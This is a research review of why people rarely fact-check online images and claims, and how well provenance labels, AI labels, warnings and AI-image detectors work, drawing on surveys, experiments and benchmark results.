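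Truth-default theory can't fully explain why people rarely check, because they are suspicious fairly often. *Survey shows how people decide what to trust online* (Hespell, 2022) describes a Poynter and YouGov survey of more than 8,500 people in seven countries, in which 62 per cent thought they saw false or misleading information at least once a week and 36 per cent thought they saw it every day. Yet the usage records suggest that very few of those suspicions lead to a check with a tool. Levine's theory explains why many fakes never arouse suspicion, but the time and effort of checking better explain why people rarely act on the suspicions they do have.

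### Caring about accuracy but not thinking about it

People say they don't want to share false news and are often good at spotting it when asked to, but they still share it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, attribute much of this sharing to inattention. Social media mixes news with family photographs and jokes and shows how many people liked each post, so users think about whether a post is funny or will please their friends and forget to ask whether it is true.

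They express this as a formula for the satisfaction (U) that a person expects from sharing a post. In simplified notation:

U = −a₁b₁F + a₂b₂C₂ + a₃b₃C₃ + …

F is how false the post is, and each C is some other quality, such as humour or agreement with the person's politics. Each b is how much the person cares about a quality. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to that quality and 0 if not, and only a few can be 1 at once. If a₁ is 0, falsehood doesn't affect the decision, however much the person dislikes sharing false news.

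The theory predicts that a reminder about accuracy should help, even if it is unrelated to the post in question. Typically, researchers ask people to rate the accuracy of one neutral headline before they decide which other headlines to share. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, this nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Across all 20 American experiments that Pennycook and Rand's group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants, accuracy prompts widened the gap by 72 per cent. Because the group included every experiment, selective publication can't have inflated that average. However, the experiments all came from one research team and mostly measured what people said they would share.

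Researchers also dispute what causes the gap. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* argues that the way researchers frame sharing questions may make people worse at distinguishing true from false when they answer. If so, the survey experiments exaggerate how inattentive people are in real life.

Field tests avoid that problem, and their effects are much smaller. Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report an experiment on 33 million Facebook users. Meta's researchers replaced a few of some users' advertisements with reminders to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the reminder reduced the share who did so again in the next hour by 2.6 per cent, or about six people in every 10,000. The reminders had no detectable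 effect over the full three weeks, during which users saw an average of 3.2 of them.

A second experiment, on Twitter, showed people about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Active users who had shared misinformation before became 3.7 to 6.3 per cent less likely to share low-quality content. Together, the two results suggest that reminders work briefly and must be repeated constantly, as one would expect if they act on attention.

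*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such tests. The researchers advertised a video about emotional manipulation to Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what people posted, probably because only about 7.5 per cent of the targeted users saw it. They got different and even opposite "significant" effects when they changed the period analysed. The Facebook experiment had far better data on who received a reminder, but its result also depends on the period, since the effect appears over an hour but not over three weeks.

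These studies measured sharing, and a reminder can reduce sharing without anyone running a check. The user may look at the headline again, find it implausible and move on. Reminders probably also prompt some checks, but we can't tell how many from the effect on sharing.

### Skill and motive

People may not check because they don't know how. Hespell reports that members of Generation Z were twice as likely as the oldest group to verify information with a search engine. But if lack of skill were the main obstacle, training should largely remove it.

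Much of the training teaches lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about a claim or whoever is making it. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) studied students who learned it in a college civics course. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that even trained people often fail to use the skill without explicit prompting. In a class test, the teacher provides the prompt by asking students whether a page is trustworthy, but nobody asks them that when they are scrolling at home.

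Qian and colleagues therefore tried adding rewards to training. They recruited 1,419 American adults and built a social media site that resembled Facebook. Each person saw four posts with real, unedited photographs. Two had accurate captions, and two had captions about some unrelated event. The researchers divided the participants into six groups. Five of these saw an infographic that taught reverse image search, and four of the five could also earn a reward:

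- $1 for each post on which they ran a reverse image search
- a badge on their profile for each post on which they ran one
- $1 for each post whose accuracy they judged correctly
- a badge for each post they judged correctly

The fifth group got the lesson but no reward. The sixth got neither and saw an infographic about travel instead. A week later, 1,147 people returned and judged the same four posts and two new ones, this time without rewards.

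The study's main measure of checking was intention, which participants reported by rating from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use reverse image search on social media in the future. The study did not track whether they later used it in their own feeds. As a rough measure of behaviour on the experimental site, the researchers also counted how many posts people right-clicked, which opens the menu containing the search. Discernment in the table is how much more credible people found the accurate posts than the misleading ones, on a scale from −4 to 4. Each cell gives the result on the first day, then the result a week later.

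| Group | Intention to check (1 to 5) | Posts right-clicked | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per search | 4.34, then 4.12 | 3.65 of 4, then 2.31 of 6 | 0.25, then 0.75 |
| Badge per search | 4.09, then 3.89 | 3.36 of 4, then 2.01 of 6 | 0.07, then 0.54 |
| $1 per correct judgment | 4.11, then 3.83 | 2.66 of 4, then 2.06 of 6 | 0.02, then 0.93 |
| Badge per correct judgment | 3.93, then 3.85 | 2.63 of 4, then 1.73 of 6 | −0.21, then 0.94 |
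| Lesson only | 3.94, then 3.69 | not recorded, then 2.05 of 6 | −0.04, then 0.68 |

The most solid result is that paying people to search raised their intention to search again, both immediately and a week later. The effect on behaviour looks much smaller. At the follow-up, people who had earned money for searching right-clicked 39 per cent of the posts, against 34 per cent for those who had only had the lesson. Average intention was well above the middle of the scale in every group, yet 35 to 43 per cent of people right-clicked nothing, even though they were on a site built for judging posts, had recently learned the technique, and were using a desktop computer, where it is easiest. Some of the right-clicks may have had another purpose, such as saving the image.

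On the first day, a badge for searching produced more right-clicks than a dollar for judging correctly. The badge had no cash value, so money can't be the main reason for the difference, and the instructions probably mattered more. People in the search groups read that they would earn a reward for using reverse image search. People in the judgment groups had to come up with that idea themselves, and about 27 per cent of them never right-clicked, which fits the inattention account rather well.

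The searches helped surprisingly little. In the group that earned $1 per search, 86 per cent of people right-clicked every post, but their discernment was only 0.25 out of a possible 4. Many may have clicked for the dollar without reading the matches. A week later, the groups rewarded for correct judgments were the most discerning. Qian and colleagues infer that rewarding results builds a more lasting skill. But those groups had received immediate feedback, and four of the six follow-up posts were repeats, so some people may have remembered which ones were false. The differences in discernment were barely statistically significant.

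Other evidence on paying for accuracy is mixed. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, tested pop-up advice and cash payments on 5,387 people. Qian and colleagues cite that study as one in which a bonus improved judgment, but they also cite work in which bonuses made no difference. Bodishtianu and colleagues found no difference either. Lack of motive is therefore at most part of the explanation. Telling people to run a check when they could run it seems to do more than giving them a reason to be right.

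### Reluctance to test welcome claims

Another explanation is that people avoid checking claims they would like to be true. If so, they should rarely check those claims and often check ones they would like to be false. But a partisan difference of this kind would not prove avoidance. Someone who thinks a senator is corrupt will find a video of that senator taking a bribe more believable than the senator's supporters will. The senator's critics might then not check simply because they have little suspicion, even if they have no wish to protect their beliefs.

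The tendency to check items that suit the other side is less consistent than one might expect. Bodishtianu and colleagues found that Democrats were nine percentage points more likely to check items that suited Republicans, but found no such tendency among Republicans. Only about 60 Republicans had the button, so the study could easily have missed one. Neither party checked items that suited its own side significantly less than neutral ones. Bodishtianu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Walter and colleagues, based on a single article on gun policy, in which people were more inclined to check information they thought was accurate, apparently to confirm it. On X, both Republicans and Democrats direct more of their fact-check requests to posts by Republicans.

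In one study from *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, 350 American crowd workers judged 20 tweet-length summaries of research, half of which the researchers had altered to contradict the real finding. Some workers earned $0.10 for each correct classification. As the title indicates, money did little to shift partisan belief, which suggests that people sincerely believe claims that suit their side and aren't just cheering for it. If so, they have little reason to suspect those claims or check them.

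### Why the best fakes attract the fewest checks

If suspicion prompts checking, the most convincing fakes will escape it. This is a selection problem, because viewers check what they find suspicious and a skilled forger tries to prevent suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people see a crude fake, which deceives 100 of them, and another 1,000 see a convincing one, which deceives 900. If 50 people check the crude fake and two check the convincing one, the tool they use may give the right answer all 52 times while almost 900 people still believe the convincing fake.

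Several of the studies suggest that people are less likely to doubt content that seems plausible. A deepfake of Tom Cruise raised no more suspicion than genuine clips. Pennycook and Rand found that accuracy prompts reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines, with a correlation of about 0.76 across 15 experiments, so even people who have just been reminded about accuracy tend to share plausible fakes. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, a study of how people judge statements about sexual harassment, found that learning the speaker had a motive to lie generally made people more doubtful, but not when the statement was of high quality.

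Confidence is also a poor guide to which items need a check. In Bodishtianu and colleagues' experiment, people checked less when an item seemed easy to judge or when they had heard of it before, but they were not much more accurate in either case. The effect of familiarity is worrying for viral items, since each new exposure could make a check less likely. To test this, the researchers invited participants back after about 16 months and showed them nine of the old items mixed with nine new ones. Participants were about 15 percentage points less likely to check the old items. However, the researchers had told everyone the correct answers at the end of the first experiment, so some people may have skipped checking the old items because they remembered the answers.

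However, participants checked false items about as often as true ones. They also checked more when a subject seemed important, which should help expose fakes about wars and elections. A political fake usually also reaches some people who oppose its message, and they have more reason to doubt it.

The finding about true and false items is weaker than it looks, because all the items came from Snopes. A claim generally appears there because somebody has already questioned it, so the experiment probably left out fakes that nobody doubts. Data on Grok requests have the same gap. Measuring this gap properly would require planting fakes of varying quality in a realistic feed and recording which ones people chose to check.

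In a few situations, people can decide whether to check based on the stakes rather than on suspicion. A family might agree always to call back before sending money, however genuine the message sounds. A better imitation of a relative's voice doesn't hide the stakes, because the request itself shows that money is involved. But the rule is practical only because such requests are rare, and nobody could follow a similar one for every political video in a feed.

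## Whether people notice, open and understand labels

A label spares viewers from having to decide which pictures to check, because the result is already next to the picture. But it informs only the people who take it in, which depends on four separate events:

1. The label appears on the viewer's screen.
2. The viewer notices it.
3. The viewer opens it, if the useful details are behind a click.
4. The viewer understands what it means.

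"Showing a label" can mean that the label appeared on a screen, or that someone noticed, opened or understood it, and fewer people reach each stage. Suppose 1,000 people scroll past a news photograph with Content Credentials. The "cr" pin appears on 800 screens, 400 people notice it, 16 open it, and nine understand the record. These figures are invented, but the platform could truthfully report that it had shown the credentials 800 times. A plain "AI-generated" label loses fewer people because nobody has to open it, though they still have to notice it and interpret the words.

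Researchers have studied understanding far more than noticing or opening, mostly by placing a label in front of people and asking about it.

### Noticing

Some viewers of a labeled post may be unable to see the label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found that Instagram limited the visibility of its AI labels on the web. TikTok displayed its own labels in the app and the browser, but some creators disclosed AI use only in a hashtag or description, which was often out of view when the post appeared. Many AI posts had no label.

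Eye tracking can record whether people look at a label on the screen. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which 40 people at a research institute read news with statements about the use of AI. In interviews afterwards, six said they had failed to notice or read the statement at least once. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis. This made sense for a study of how disclosures affect reading, but it means the main results describe only people who noticed the statements.

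Six of the 40 participants (15 per cent) were excluded for missing a statement, though the share of statements missed may be lower, since one lapse was enough for exclusion. The general public would probably miss more, because most participants were under 35, they rated their own knowledge of AI at 26 out of 30 on average, and they were reading articles in a study rather than scrolling through a feed.

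People scroll quickly. *Discovering why people believe disinformation about healthcare* cites a Facebook finding that people spent an average of 1.7 seconds on each item on a phone and 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer. It also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which participants spent about 7.5 seconds on each post. The Facebook figures are old and the posts differed, but if people do read several times more slowly in laboratories, laboratory studies will overstate how noticeable labels are.

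Research on advertising gives mixed results. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* finds that people often don't look at the health warnings in tobacco and alcohol advertisements at all, and look only briefly when they do. American warnings were usually small blocks of black-and-white text, and in one sample they took up 3.2 per cent of the advertisement. But in *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) showed fashion advertisements to 60 women and found that the women did look at labels warning of digital alteration. A "cr" pin in the corner of a photograph seems closer to the tobacco warning, since it is tiny and competes for attention with a picture chosen for its appeal.

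Looking at a label also takes time away from the picture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) labelled some faces as AI-generated and others as human, and recorded participants' eye movements and brain activity. Participants didn't look at labelled images for longer overall, but divided their time differently. Both kinds of label strengthened the brain's early response to a face by similar amounts. People may therefore notice that there is a label before they take in which one it is, and someone who scrolls on after a second may never take that in.

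Engagement figures indirectly measure whether people notice labels outside the laboratory, because a label that nobody notices can't change what people like or share. *Made with AI* (2025) used six experiments and TikTok data from after AI disclosures began, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a research summary by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, reports that likes fell by 7 to 8 per cent in a study in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. However, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok.

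Even a reliable figure for lost likes wouldn't show how many people noticed the label, because that depends on how often noticing it stops someone from liking the post. If it stops half of the people who would otherwise have liked the post, a 7.5 per cent fall in likes means that about 15 per cent of them noticed the label. If it stops only one in ten, 75 per cent noticed. The strength of the reaction probably varies with the label. Futurum Careers' *Can eye-tracking uncover the secrets of social media advertising?* describes a study of advertising in a mock Instagram feed, in which people who noticed a "sponsored" label or a call-to-action button usually stopped engaging with the post. If AI labels put people off as strongly, a fall of 7 or 8 per cent would mean that few people noticed them.

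### Opening

The best figure on whether people open labels comes from a University of Bergen experiment. For *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues recruited 202 British and American adults in 2025 to choose and read articles on a mock news site. One group saw no labels, another saw a C2PA label, and two more saw an "Image Trust Score", one in colour and the other in black and white. The score was a letter grade modelled on European nutrition labels. Participants could click the label or a question mark beside it to open an explanation.

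Four per cent of the people shown the C2PA label opened its explanation, compared with 2 per cent for the coloured score and 6 per cent for the black-and-white score. Each group had roughly 50 people, so these percentages amount to about two, one and three people, too few to show which design attracts more clicks. Hardly anyone clicked, even though each person had three chances, one in each article they read.

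The rate at which people would open a "cr" pin could be higher or lower than 4 per cent. Full articles in the experiment already showed the detailed version of the label, so participants could see the source of the image without clicking. Somebody who sees only a pin has more to gain from opening it. But the participants were using computers, had agreed to take part in a study and had just answered questions about their trust in the news. People scrolling on phones would have less reason to click. Forstner and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked the option, disliked the extra effort or thought they already knew what the label meant.

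Thinking that they already knew is the most worrying explanation, because many of them were wrong.

### Understanding

At the end of the Bergen experiment, participants chose one or more answers from a list to show what they thought the label represented. Forty-four per cent of those who had seen a label chose "How trustworthy the article is". The label described only the image, so they had mistaken information about a photograph for a rating of the article. Eight per cent thought the label showed how much readers liked the article.

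The true rate of misunderstanding was probably higher than 44 per cent, because Forstner and colleagues marked generously. The only accurate answer for the C2PA label was that it showed how much verified information was available about how the picture was made and edited. They also accepted "How trustworthy the image is" and "How much of the picture is real/fake". Those answers may suit a trust score, but they don't describe a C2PA record, which can be valid for a staged photograph or an AI image.

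People's ratings showed the same confusion. All three labels significantly increased trust in the article, but none significantly increased trust in the image. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on image trust, but a label on a photograph should not increase trust in the article more clearly than trust in the photograph.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, found a related confusion among 595 British and American social media users. Participants rated how far they agreed with a claim about each of nine images and videos in a mock Twitter feed. They then saw the same feed with a provenance icon on every item, which they could click to see the item's editing history. Before this second round, the researchers showed them a picture of the icon and how to open it. A couple of participants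 said they wouldn't have noticed it otherwise.

For fakes made by combining several pictures, the records lowered agreement with the false claims by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. But about half of the participants saw a feed in which some records were marked "incomplete", meaning that the item had been edited with software that didn't update the record, or "invalid", meaning that the record had been tampered with. Among people who saw a genuine news photograph marked "invalid", agreement with the true claim about it fell by 1.16 points more than among people who saw it with an ordinary icon. An "incomplete" mark on another genuine news photograph had an effect of 0.43 points.

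Some loss of trust is reasonable when somebody has tampered with a record, but much less so when the record has a gap, which could come from a newsroom cropping a picture with old software. One participant wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "something more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Another wasn't sure whether "invalid" meant that the image had failed a check or that the check itself had gone wrong. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

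Participants nonetheless rated their own understanding of the icons and panels at an average of 4.11 out of 5. In the Bergen experiment, people who saw the C2PA label also often overestimated how well they understood it. Asking people whether a label is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understand it.

Feng and colleagues tried four names for the label, "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" and "Content Provenance", and found no significant difference in self-rated understanding or in people's judgments. Several participants asked for red, amber and green icons instead. These would be quicker to read, but a green icon on a deceptive picture with a valid record would encourage the mistake people were already making.

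The words on AI labels are more familiar. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, summarises earlier research in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. People can therefore tell a label about how a picture was made from one about deception, at least when a researcher asks what the words mean.

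People may not distinguish between "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels while looking at posts. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events shown had taken place. Some participants saw "AI-generated" on three of the AI images, while others saw "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label by 0.093. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and don't process its exact meaning.

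That may be so, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The text under both labels said that the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" version only added that it might mislead. Also, the question was whether the event had happened, and anyone who learns that AI made the picture already has good reason to doubt it. However, an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, found that "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27.

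People also seem to distinguish between degrees of AI use. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes studies in which engagement with identical content fell substantially when it was labeled as fully AI-generated, and fell significantly less when it was labeled as AI-enhanced. The participants must have read the wording, since the two labels had different effects.

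The harder problem is that an AI label can make people doubt whether a post is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a UK sample rated text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had little other effect. Doubting AI text may be reasonable, because chatbots sometimes invent facts. But an AI illustration doesn't make a true news report false. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a review of research on AI labels, also reports confusion about what they mean.

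More detail can help people who have time to read it. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators could state which parts of an image AI had made, which tools they had used and why. Fifteen viewers examined nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. Those who approved of a creator's disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed, so some apparently judged whether the creator was honest about how the image was made separately from whether it was true to the war. The study was small, however, and its participants examined posts more closely than people typically do on social media.

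A label may not make a message less persuasive, even when people understand it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as geoengineering or importing drugs. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The AI label didn't make the argument less persuasive, even when people correctly recognised that AI had written it, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note. This shouldn't be alarming in itself, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But the value of a picture offered as evidence of an event depends on where it came from.

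### Effects when people can hardly miss the label

The largest experiment on Content Credentials found clear benefits for news organisations. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed article previews to 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three previews from an outlet the public trusts more, such as BBC News, and three from one it trusts less, such as The Sun. The photographs had either nothing beneath them or one of three versions of the credentials. The table shows how much each version raised average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no credentials.

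| What people saw | Clarity about the image's origin | Credibility of the image | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | 1.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full details, including verification and edits | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The large gains in clarity are unsurprising, since people who can see a date will agree that it is clear. The gains in trust depend heavily on detail, and the logo alone did not raise trust in American outlets. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more trust than others.

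Participants in this experiment didn't have to click to see the details. On a site that shows only a pin, most people would get just the logo and a few would open the full panel. If everyone noticed the logo and 4 per cent opened the panel, the average gain in trust would be about 0.14 points, not 0.50. If only half noticed the logo, the gain would be about 0.07. The 4 per cent comes from the Bergen experiment and is only a rough guide, but the gain would still be below 0.2 if three times as many people opened the panel. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that displaying the label and image so prominently probably increased the effects.

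It is also unclear whether the additional trust was deserved. The researchers used placeholder text for the edits and made up some other details when they couldn't find the real ones, which participants had no way of knowing. In a real record, a signature would identify who vouched for the details, but people who respond mainly to the amount of detail would also put more trust in a careless or dishonest publisher that supplied plenty of it.

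The BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that 83 per cent of participants in a BBC trial said that they trusted the media more after seeing its Content Credentials, and 96 per cent found them useful. But the 1,200 participants chose to take part and answered only three multiple-choice questions. People who volunteer to give feedback on a provenance panel have already noticed it, and are probably more interested in provenance than most readers. The BBC's separate quantitative research is a better guide, and it found that the information had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some increases.

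In all these studies, the researchers gave people a good chance to see the label, and several asked about it directly. The results therefore estimate a label's effect on people who notice it. The effect in a feed is smaller, because the average includes people who scroll past without noticing the label.

### A trial in people's own feeds

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested labels in people's real browsing. The researchers encouraged a random half of a large American panel to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that places a coloured shield beside links to news sites. The shield is green if NewsGuard's journalists rate the site as reliable and red if they rate it as unreliable. Clicking it shows the reasons for the rating. The trial ran for three to four weeks in the summer of 2020, and 3,337 people completed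 both surveys. Of these, 968 also shared records of the sites they visited.

On average, the NewsGuard shields didn't change how much unreliable news people read, whether they believed false stories about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, or how much they trusted the media. The trial was large enough to rule out even small average effects. Failure to install the extension doesn't explain the result, since 95 per cent of the NewsGuard group had it working at the first check and 80 per cent passed both checks.

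This doesn't prove that people ignored the shields. Aslett and colleagues knew which sites people visited but not what appeared on their screens, so they couldn't count how often anyone saw a shield. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google results pages, one of the main places the shields appeared. More than 65 per cent of participants had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, so they had no habit of visiting such sites for a red shield to change.

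Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4 per cent during the trial. It rose by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after the free version ended and the colours stopped reflecting reliability. Aslett and colleagues think that people may have gradually learned which sites to avoid. That is possible, but the effect could easily be chance. They hadn't planned this analysis, the group was small, and the effect grew after the treatment stopped.

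NewsGuard rates whole websites rather than single pictures, which is, if anything, an easier task. Its red shield warns people directly that a site is unreliable, and they see the same rating each time they come across that site. A provenance pin gives no rating, and the record behind it differs for each picture.

### Labels compared with training

*Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) reports a trial by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, of labels that told people directly that a post had been flagged as fake. In March 2025, 6,000 UK adults judged whether 15 social media posts, five of them false, were true or false and rated their confidence. Some participants saw a label on every false post stating that independent fact-checkers, or an AI system, had flagged it as fake. Others saw a note from "community members" with an explanation. Some took a short quiz beforehand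 on how to spot false content, and some of those also saw a reminder halfway through the feed.

The score for each post ran from 0 (complete confidence in the wrong answer) to 100 (complete confidence in the right one). The table gives average scores for seven of the 12 groups.

| What participants received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.6 |
| Community notes | 66.5 |
| Fact-checker label | 68.0 |
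| AI verification label | 68.7 |
| Quiz and reminder | 69.0 |
| Quiz | 70.0 |
| Quiz, reminder and fact-checker label | 70.8 |

The labels had little effect. They were on every false post and no true ones, so a participant who noticed and believed them could have marked all five false posts correctly, and one who also worked out the pattern could have got all 15 posts right. The average was 68, so many participants either didn't notice the labels or didn't believe them, and the results don't show which. Community notes alone raised the share of false posts that people identified correctly by less than one percentage point.

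The quiz worked better than the labels, even though it gave no information about any of the 15 posts. Across the relevant groups, training without labels averaged about 69.5, labels without training about 67.7, and the two together about 70.4. Ofcom concludes that the two work best together, and the combination of quiz, reminder and fact-checker label scored highest. But it beat the quiz alone by less than one point, and the reminder seems to have added nothing, so most of the improvement came from the quiz.

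This test favoured training more than real life would. Participants took the quiz immediately before the test, whereas a label would still be there weeks later. Ofcom also asked them about the truth of every post and paid a six-pence bonus for each correct answer, but the earlier research on lateral reading suggests that people often don't use such skills unprompted. The posts contained false claims in general, and Ofcom warns that the results might differ for false content made with AI.

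### The lesson from web browsers

Browser makers have faced the same problem for much longer. For many years browsers displayed a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted, and security advice told people to look for it. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to do online banking tasks and removed the signs of a secure connection. No participant withheld a password because the signs were missing. The researchers then removed a personal picture that the bank's site displayed to prove it was genuine, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in.

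People who did see the padlock often thought it meant that the site was honest. It meant only that the connection was hard to intercept, and a fraudulent site can have an encrypted connection too. When Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock, it reported that only 11 per cent of participants in its research had understood the icon's precise meaning. The "cr" pin has the same weakness, since it confirms a record but people take it to confirm a picture or even an article.

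Warnings that fill the whole page work much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software or password-stealing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. People can't miss a full-page warning, and it makes turning back easier than continuing.

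Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2021) applied this contrast to false news in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*. As participants searched for information, the researchers showed them warnings either beside the content or on a separate page they had to click through. Participants routinely ignored the warnings beside the content, but they noticed the full-page ones and often looked for another source. In a follow-up with eight full-page designs, neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm explained why people changed their behavior, so the interruption itself may have caused most of the effect.

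Warning pages are more promising for reducing visits to false stories than for helping people understand where a picture came from, because people can turn back without reading them. Browser makers can rely on interruption alone because turning back from a site that steals passwords is the right response, whatever the visitor understands.

Most AI images are legitimate, such as advertisements, jokes, illustrations or holiday photographs with a stranger removed. If a platform covered every one with a warning, people would soon learn to click through. Akhawe and Felt's data suggest that even full-page warnings can become routine. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of warnings that the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity, a problem that often has an innocent cause, such as an expired certificate. Firefox users did so only about a third of the time, so design matters too.

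Once most websites used encryption, Chrome could stop drawing attention to secure pages and mark the insecure ones instead. Provenance tools lack this option. Most pictures online still have no Content Credentials, so a warning about missing credentials would appear on nearly every picture in a feed.

A platform could interrupt users only for pictures that are both made with AI and seriously misleading, which would keep the interruptions rare enough for people to notice. But a watermark or signed record can show only that AI made the picture, so someone would still have to judge whether the post was misleading.

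## Whether better detection matters when few people use it

A detector does nothing for people who see a fake and don't check it, and usually that is nearly everyone who sees it. Making detectors more accurate may therefore protect surprisingly few people. The argument has four steps:

1. A check protects a viewer from a fake only if the viewer runs it, the tool gives the right answer, and the viewer acts on that answer.
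2. The number of viewers protected is therefore the number of views multiplied by three rates, one for each condition.
3. The checking rate is very low.
4. Making a fairly accurate tool more accurate therefore protects few extra people.

As a formula:

viewers protected = views × checking rate × detection rate × share who act

The detection rate is the share of checked fakes that the tool flags as fake. Acting means disbelieving the fake, or at least not sharing it. For simplicity, the formula counts every view as a different person.

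Suppose a fake gets 1,000,000 views. All the rates in this table are assumptions.

| Scenario | Checking rate | Detection rate | Share who act | Viewers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 70% | 11,200 |
| Better detector | 2% | 99% | 70% | 13,860 |
| Perfect detector | 2% | 100% | 70% | 14,000 |
| Original detector, more checking | 20% | 80% | 70% | 112,000 |

Even the perfect detector leaves 986,000 viewers unprotected. A checking rate of 2 per cent is high, given how rarely people seem to use these tools. At one check per 5,000 views, the original detector would protect 112 people and a perfect one would protect 140.

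Raising any of the three rates by a tenth protects a tenth more people, so going from 80 to 88 per cent detection helps as much as going from 2 to 2.2 per cent checking. The multiplication alone therefore doesn't show that accuracy is a poor investment. That conclusion depends on how far each rate can rise. Detection at 80 per cent can improve by only a quarter, while checking at 2 per cent could in principle grow fiftyfold.

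It also leaves out how hard each improvement is to achieve. Nobody has shown how to persuade people to check ten times as often, and the reminders and rewards researchers have tried had modest effects. A campaign that raised checking by 5 per cent, from 2 to 2.1 per cent of views, would protect 560 more people. The upgrade to 99 per cent detection would protect 2,660 more, so it is worth pursuing if engineers can deliver it, even though few people check.

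Accuracy is also worth more when checking is common. At a 20 per cent checking rate, the same upgrade would protect another 26,600 people.

### How accurate the tools are now

A detection rate of 80 per cent is too high an estimate for the fakes people actually come across. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events. Reviewers confirmed each one from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems. The table gives the average for each type, with the best single system in the last row.

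| System | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (10) | 28% | 12% |
| Language models specialised in image forensics (6) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose AI models (8) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 2% |

Gemini had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's accuracy on fakes and on genuine photographs. It scored 79 per cent, and guessing would score 50. A few systems caught slightly more fakes but flagged many more genuine photographs as fake.

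All ten visual detectors did worse than they had on older test collections. One averaged 95 per cent balanced accuracy across eight of those collections but only 61 per cent in this test. An advertised accuracy figure may therefore be nearly useless to a viewer who doesn't know which images the developer used to measure it.

Trying a second tool often wouldn't help either, since 37 per cent of the fakes got past at least three quarters of the systems. Small edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of these cases most systems accepted both versions. In one, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the systems could tell the two versions apart.

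The general-purpose models relied partly on what surrounded the picture. When the researchers cropped posts to the image alone, these models caught 13 percentage points fewer fakes on average, because cropping sometimes removed a visible watermark or a caption that made the claim implausible. Cropping improved the visual detectors' results by five points. People will probably get better results by giving a chatbot the whole post and a visual detector only the image.

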